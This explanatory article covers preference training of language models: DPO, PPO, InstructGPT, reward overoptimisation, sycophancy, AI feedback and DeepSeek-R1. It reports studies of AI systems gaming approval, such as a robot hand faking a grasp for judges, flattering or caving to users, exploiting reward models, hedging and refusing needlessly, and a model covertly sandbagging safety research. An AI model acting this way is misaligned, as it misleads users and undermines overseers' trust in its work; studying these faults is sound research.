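The example of the two replies shows that the algebra works. With β at 0.5, the best policy raised the better reply from 10% to 45% and lowered the other from 90% to 55%. The difference inside the brackets is 0.5 × ln(4.51) − 0.5 × ln(0.61) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is the original reward gap, which again gives a predicted preference of 73%.

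Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model gives the rejected response a higher implied reward than the preferred one. Without this weighting, the model could produce nonsense.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred response becomes 3 times less probable and the other becomes 30 times less probable, the loss falls just as much as if the preferred one became 10 times more probable and the other stayed the same. A policy can therefore become less likely to write either response, and the loss does not control what it writes instead. When every judge makes the same choice, the loss also keeps falling as the difference between the changes grows, so β alone doesn't stop the policy from moving further from the reference.

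#### DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat the original ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

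The comparison on dialogue was weaker because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-N, which generates many responses (here 128) and keeps the one with the highest reward. DPO did about as well while generating only one response.

These results show that DPO can match PPO on small models and short texts with much less computation. But DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often generated by other models. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's current outputs, so training can respond to new mistakes as they appear, provided that the reward model gives them low scores.

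### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined these steps to train InstructGPT to handle general requests. They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a screening test, which included spotting sensitive content and ranking answers in the same order as the researchers.

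Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. But GPT-3's users rarely wrote plain instructions, so the contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. The team used three sets:

| Stage | Prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Wrote a good response |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Ranked four to nine responses |
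| Reinforcement learning with PPO | About 31,000 | Nothing |

Ranking several responses at once let the contractors produce more comparisons in the same time. Ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded at least about 200,000 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are very similar, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs. The team fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs in one training step.

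Each ranking usually came from a single contractor. When several people judged the same responses, they agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even for the largest policy, because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

#### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Fine-tuning on demonstrations accounted for part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning then added more.

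GPT-3 had not been trained to answer requests, so it often lost by not attempting the task. The result therefore does not mean that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. Many of the test prompts also came from people already using InstructGPT, though the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained invented information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but far more when told to be toxic, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

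To check whether the model had only learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it, the team hired other people who had not produced any training data. These people preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors. Reward models also predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data almost as accurately (69.6%) as the choices of those in it (72.4%). But the new people came from the same agencies, so these results are weak evidence of what a wider public would prefer.

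#### Other languages and code

More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a computer program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite right.

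Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was. InstructGPT also often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, GPT-3 must already have learned French and programming in pretraining. The feedback seems to have taught it a general habit of doing what the user asks, which it then applied to skills that the contractors' feedback hardly covered.

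Training on human preferences can also teach a model less useful habits, such as unnecessary hedging. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

#### Losses on benchmarks

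Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the policy maximised:

average reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

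The number γ sets how much the last term counts. Adding this term reduced the performance losses on every test without making the contractors like the responses less. The new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, but still did worse on translation, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. Raising β instead lowered the reward considerably and still did not recover all the lost performance.

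#### How much computing it took

Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does a million billion operations a second for one day. Reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60 petaflop/s-days. These were about 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

Most of the computing therefore went into the stage that needed no labels, while a small team of contractors had a large effect on how the model behaved. These figures exclude the contractors' pay and the time researchers spent supervising them.

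### Preference training in 2026

Many open models are trained in the same order as Olmo 3, with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Tülu 3, an earlier set of open models, also followed this order.

DPO now also takes little compute. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of how to weight tokens in preference training, used about 209,000 pairs and a β of 0.1 to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One pass over the pairs took about 40 GPU-hours. The PPO run on summaries took 7,680 GPU-hours for a model of nearly the same size, though part of the difference comes from faster chips.

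Preference training began as a way to match human tastes, but Ettinger and colleagues use it mainly to make Olmo 3 more capable. By that stage, imitating more good answers had stopped helping, but the model could still learn from the difference between those answers and much worse ones. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the researchers used 125,000 pairs of this type, another 125,000 that a GPT model had judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

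DPO can still go wrong in ways that depend on the model's design. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using similar pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The first attempt at DPO made the model less accurate than it was after fine-tuning. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the parts of the model, which suited the higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these off, DPO improved the responses without harming the model's reasoning.

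Some developers still prefer reinforcement learning with a reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, uses it instead of DPO so that the rewards apply to the policy's own responses. The recipe takes prompts from public datasets and scores the responses with a publicly downloadable reward model, so it needs no new human labels.

Reward models can now learn from people's written feedback on responses as well as from which response they preferred. *RRC* (2026) trained some of its reward models on 40,500 comparisons that included such feedback. These models write out a comparison of the responses before choosing one, so people's reasons become part of the training data.

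The KL penalty is no longer universal either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model learned to write research plans that another model graded against a list of criteria. Later in training, the penalty made the plans worse on some criteria, and removing it gave better results. A policy whose reward depends on human taste may still need the penalty, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those that people have compared.

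## What goes wrong when a model is trained on human approval?

Human feedback rewards the answers that people judge best, which are not always the best answers. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. A chatbot can similarly win approval by inventing a reference that nobody checks or by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

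### Too much optimisation

The reward model that predicts people's choices would make mistakes even if the people never did. To measure the effect of these mistakes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of a response. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses.

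When they trained a policy to maximise a proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score was still going up. This is called overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL between the policy and the model it started from, and the starting model's score is zero. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains fade. This β is not the β of the KL penalty. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

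| d | KL in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

Larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. In the example, cutting β to 0.35 would move the peak out to 6.4 and raise it to 2.2.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study gives no explicit formula for the effect of data.

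Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. A response that scores one point higher on the proxy then scores 0.75 points higher on the gold score on average, so the gold score should still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its scores are unreliable.

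In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not solve the problem, though the result may depend on the settings. The same rise and fall also appears with methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

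- **Feedback.** The assistants gave more positive comments on a poem, argument or maths solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- **Challenges.** The user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggested answers.** A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
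- **Repeated mistakes.** When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, assistants that could name the real poet often discussed it as Plath's.

To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. People also favoured truthful responses.

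No single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, that the starting model gives each half the time, and that 56% of judges choose the agreeable one. If the reward model learns this exactly, the formula for the best policy from the previous section gives:

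policy's odds = (judges' odds)^(1/β)

Here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The judges prefer the agreeable answer by 56 to 44, or odds of 1.27 to 1. With β at 0.1, the policy's odds are about 11 to 1, so it gives the agreeable answer 92% of the time.

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and the measured effect on sycophancy was mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. When the team instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two kinds decreased.

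The reward model also often scored persuasive errors above true answers. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared truthful corrections with sycophantic answers selected to be convincing. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human judges, who were not allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

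#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note from a few days earlier, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

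The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial could not make up for this, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and undertook to:

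- block a release over problems with behaviour, even if trial users like the model
- give more weight to the opinions of hands-on testers
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

#### Which stage of training causes it

Sycophancy often starts before preference training, which many researchers blame for it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where a higher figure means more sycophancy.

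| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Olmo 3's largest increase in sycophancy on opinions came in the final stage of reinforcement learning, after DPO.

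This does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because many of the fine-tuning examples came from models that had already been through preference training. The judges' tastes may have reached the new models through those examples, but Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why studies of the question disagree. A model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion's influence is at least as large as the model's original lead:

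lead = ln(probability of its own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%, its own answer has a lead of 2.1, measured as the natural log of the ratio between them. At 50% and 30%, the lead is only 0.5. A suggestion with an influence of 1 on this scale would change the model's answer in the second case but not the first. A model that becomes more certain during training may therefore change its answers less often, even though users influence it just as much.

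Yao and colleagues measured two kinds of deference separately in 13 versions of open models. Every base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source, so this kind of deference comes from pretraining. When a user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, while all the post-trained versions changed theirs more often.

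That seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where the base model gave way most. But Yang and colleagues' simulated users went on to offer arguments and citations, so the two studies probably measured different things.

#### Current models

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for support. One user, for example, wants help to justify manipulating test data before a performance review. The models gave in, flattered the user or otherwise failed in 26% to 64% of conversations. Another language model judged the conversations, and nearly all the failures it cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

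The team then told the models to put accuracy first. This cut sycophancy sharply, but more replies ignored or distorted what the user said about their feelings. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, did better overall.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
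| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the conversations to be difficult. They also wrote the third prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere.

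It is unclear whether sycophancy is getting worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and reports no significant trend since 2024, although every model gave users more arguments for their view than against it. But a Russian news article by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which sycophancy had grown while invented references had almost disappeared.

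### Confident guessing

Judges who cannot check an answer may prefer a confident one to "I don't know". Many automatic tests also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points more, on average, than admitting ignorance.

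OpenAI's summary of that work compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, despite its far higher error rate.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match:

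penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the required confidence. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. This works when the right answers are known. When people supply the reward, they need the time and knowledge to check the answers. The instructions they receive also need care, since InstructGPT's contractors seem to have taught it to hedge unnecessarily.

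### Long answers

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so judges tend to choose them. If longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself and give high scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues tested how much response length matters in RLHF. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The result also casts doubt on the evaluations, since the judges may have favoured longer responses too.

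One of the more direct remedies is *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a reward model that produces two scores. Training makes one score follow length and keeps the other as unrelated to length as possible. The developer then uses only the second score for reinforcement learning. This may also remove some of the reward for detail that readers want.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers too similar. Suppose a model can produce two good jokes about coffee, and 60% of judges prefer the first. With β at 0.1, by the formula for the policy's odds, the model tells the first joke 98% of the time, even though the judges made no mistakes and 40% of them prefer the second.

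In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models trained with RLHF to models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar requests better, but their responses were much less varied.

Users can recover some of the variety with a different prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) suggests asking for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from an ordinary request. The method works because the model can still produce less common answers, even though it rarely gives them first.

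### Whose judgement the model learns

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI accepted that no single default personality could suit them all. The company still has to decide whose judgements to train on. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that judges can have. They can extend the designers' views to new cases, supply evidence, or hold some authority over how the model behaves. The role affects whom a developer should hire and what to do when the judges disagree.

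| Role | Whom to choose | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' views | People who judge as the designers would | Treat it as error; the designers can overrule anyone |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually go with the majority |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what others think | Record the percentages |
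| Authority | A random or representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because they ranked answers as its researchers did, which fits the first role. In that role, high agreement between judges was a good sign. If the judges were supposed to represent the public, it might mean that the company had hired people who were too alike.

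Coyne recommends using separate procedures to judge separate qualities. A developer could ask doctors whether medical advice is correct, for example, and a cross-section of the public whether a joke is offensive. If the developer combines the two in a single question about which answer is "better", no one can tell whose expertise or authority the result reflects.

One objection to the idea that judges hold authority is that the company writes their instructions and pays them. Coyne replies that organisations can give up some of their own power, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But if a company can ignore what its judges decide whenever it likes, they are only giving advice, and few AI companies have explicitly agreed to be bound by their judges.

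### Which faults more labels could fix

Having more people judge each answer helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five judges is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a convincing misconception leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, and adding more such judges would make the labels worse. Judges with expertise, more time or access to sources could do better, though each label would cost more.

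**Faults of the reward model.** More labels are most useful here, especially if people judge the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by:

β × d × log k

In the earlier example, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak score of 1.8. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

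Sharma and colleagues' results suggest how much a better reward model could reduce sycophancy. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picks were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, but not to zero, apparently because some sets of responses contained no truthful answer.

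Optimisation can cause faults even when the labels are accurate. Training can turn a 60% preference in the labels into behaviour that the model shows 98% of the time. More labels would not prevent this, but developers can stop training earlier, use a stronger KL penalty or reward variety directly. Reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that nobody intended to reward. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the problem had grown during reinforcement learning.

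## Can AI feedback and automatic checks replace human labels?

In 2022, OpenAI's contractors wrote or ranked the responses used to train InstructGPT. In 2025, other models wrote most of Olmo 3's demonstrations, and its final rewards came from automatic checks and a model acting as judge. People still contributed, but much of their work came earlier or took a different form.

### Demonstrations written by a model

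Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own fine-tuning data. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Software puts eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, usually six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 adds new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task.
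3. GPT-3 writes an input for the task, if it needs one, and a response.
4. Software removes instructions that are too similar to existing ones or that involve images, and adds the rest to the pool.

For classification tasks, GPT-3 had to choose the label first and then write an input to match. When it wrote the input first, most of its inputs had the same label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without errors.

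This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% made sense, but only 58% of the responses were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks, measured by overlap with a reference answer, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

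GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new facts from text it wrote itself. Before fine-tuning, it mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Even a wrong response can teach a model to attempt the task and then stop, so the result fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities. In a separate test on everyday requests, the gains almost stopped after about 16,000 instructions.

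#### Learning from a stronger model

Wang and colleagues also had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite the responses to the generated instructions. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten responses did 10% better in human ratings. Training on a stronger model's output is a form of distillation, in which the stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes that the Alpaca model was trained in the same way, on requests from the Self-Instruct method and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

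The student copies the teacher's mistakes and tone as well as its good answers. Wang and colleagues warn that generated data may strengthen social biases. They also expect such data to help most with the kinds of requests that were common in the pretraining text.

Distillation lets a developer reuse the human labels that went into the teacher. This can happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentions that the web pages used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the company had not added deliberately.

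### Constitutional AI

In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the model became evasive about sensitive subjects in general. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would explain its objections instead. They also wanted to train it without human labels of harm, so they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

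They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful. Suppose that a user asks it for help to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The first stage works as follows:

1. The model answers the request and recommends an app.
2. Software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
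3. The model rewrites its answer to remove the harmful advice. Software runs steps 2 and 3 four times.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answers without criticising them first.

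In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model then answers a multiple-choice question about which response better fits a principle. Under one principle, the better response is the one "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that this model assigns to the two responses become the label.

Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The reinforcement learning step was then the same as with human feedback.

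They also tried having the judging model write out its reasoning before it chose. This made its probabilities overconfident, close to 0% or 100%, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% reduced the largest gap to about 0.4 and gave better results.

Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and the final models were almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured them, because the workers in the final test had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply, while the people who made the older labels had no such instructions. New human labels made under the same instructions might have worked just as well.

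With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Developers can rewrite principles without collecting new labels, and the public can read 16 principles much more easily than tens of thousands of comparisons. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally for research and think a wider group of people should write those for real products.

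### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They had a large PaLM 2 model label the pairs in existing datasets of human comparisons. They then trained one small policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and people judged the results.

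| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The fine-tuned model's responses were harmless 64% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they had no significant preference between them on summaries or helpful dialogue.

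At these 2023 prices, labelling the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's summary project would cost about $43,000 with people and $3,900 with a model. The estimates leave out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the model. The model's choice depended partly on which response came first, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. The AI price covers both queries.

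The AI labels differed from the human ones. For summaries, a reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Yet the final policies were about equally good, so a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good the resulting policy will be.

A judge does not have to be stronger than the model it trains. When the small PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the same model served as both judge and starting policy. The judge scored responses from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the new policy 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognise a good response more reliably than it can write one.

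Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. Collecting more labels from that model does not remove its biases, so some researchers combine many AI labels with a smaller number of good human ones. However, Lee and colleagues got no improvement from combining the two.

### Rewards from automatic checks

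Software can check some answers without a human or AI judge. It can compare a number with the correct answer to a maths problem, or run a program to see whether it passes a set of tests. DeepSeek used such verifiable rewards to train R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model that was given no demonstrations. Guo and colleagues suspected that learning from human solutions would limit the model, because people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work.

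The team started from a base model with 671 billion parameters. They used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, with markers around each. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the markers, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. The team avoided a learned reward model because they had found that the model being trained learns to exploit it in long runs.

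Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 problems, so the 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million responses. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The responses also became much longer, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. Guo and colleagues emphasise that nobody had taught it these strategies directly. But the pretraining text contained a lot of worked reasoning, some of it written by other models, so the base model may already have learned them.

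#### Group-relative optimisation

R1-Zero used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value model and instead compares each response with other responses to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gives eight answers. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for the wrong ones, with clipping as in PPO.

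| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A correct answer has the largest effect when the model usually gets the problem wrong. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

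GRPO doesn't need a value model, which can take as much memory and computing as the policy itself. Value is also hard to estimate during long reasoning, because later steps may correct a response that looks wrong halfway through. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less memory and computing and is easier to use.

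#### Why DeepSeek brought back demonstrations

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing, which its training had not covered. To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the base model and added supervised data:

1. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and software kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on them.
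2. Reinforcement learning used automatic checks plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.
3. The team fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of reasoning and other material, including writing.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for other requests.

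The table shows the scores after each step.

| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

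Demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions and chatting, but at first much worse at maths. The final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the science questions. Guo and colleagues say they added the first demonstrations mainly to improve users' experience, because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's thoughts. They warn that this style can also make people trust the model too much.

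### New ability or more reliable ability

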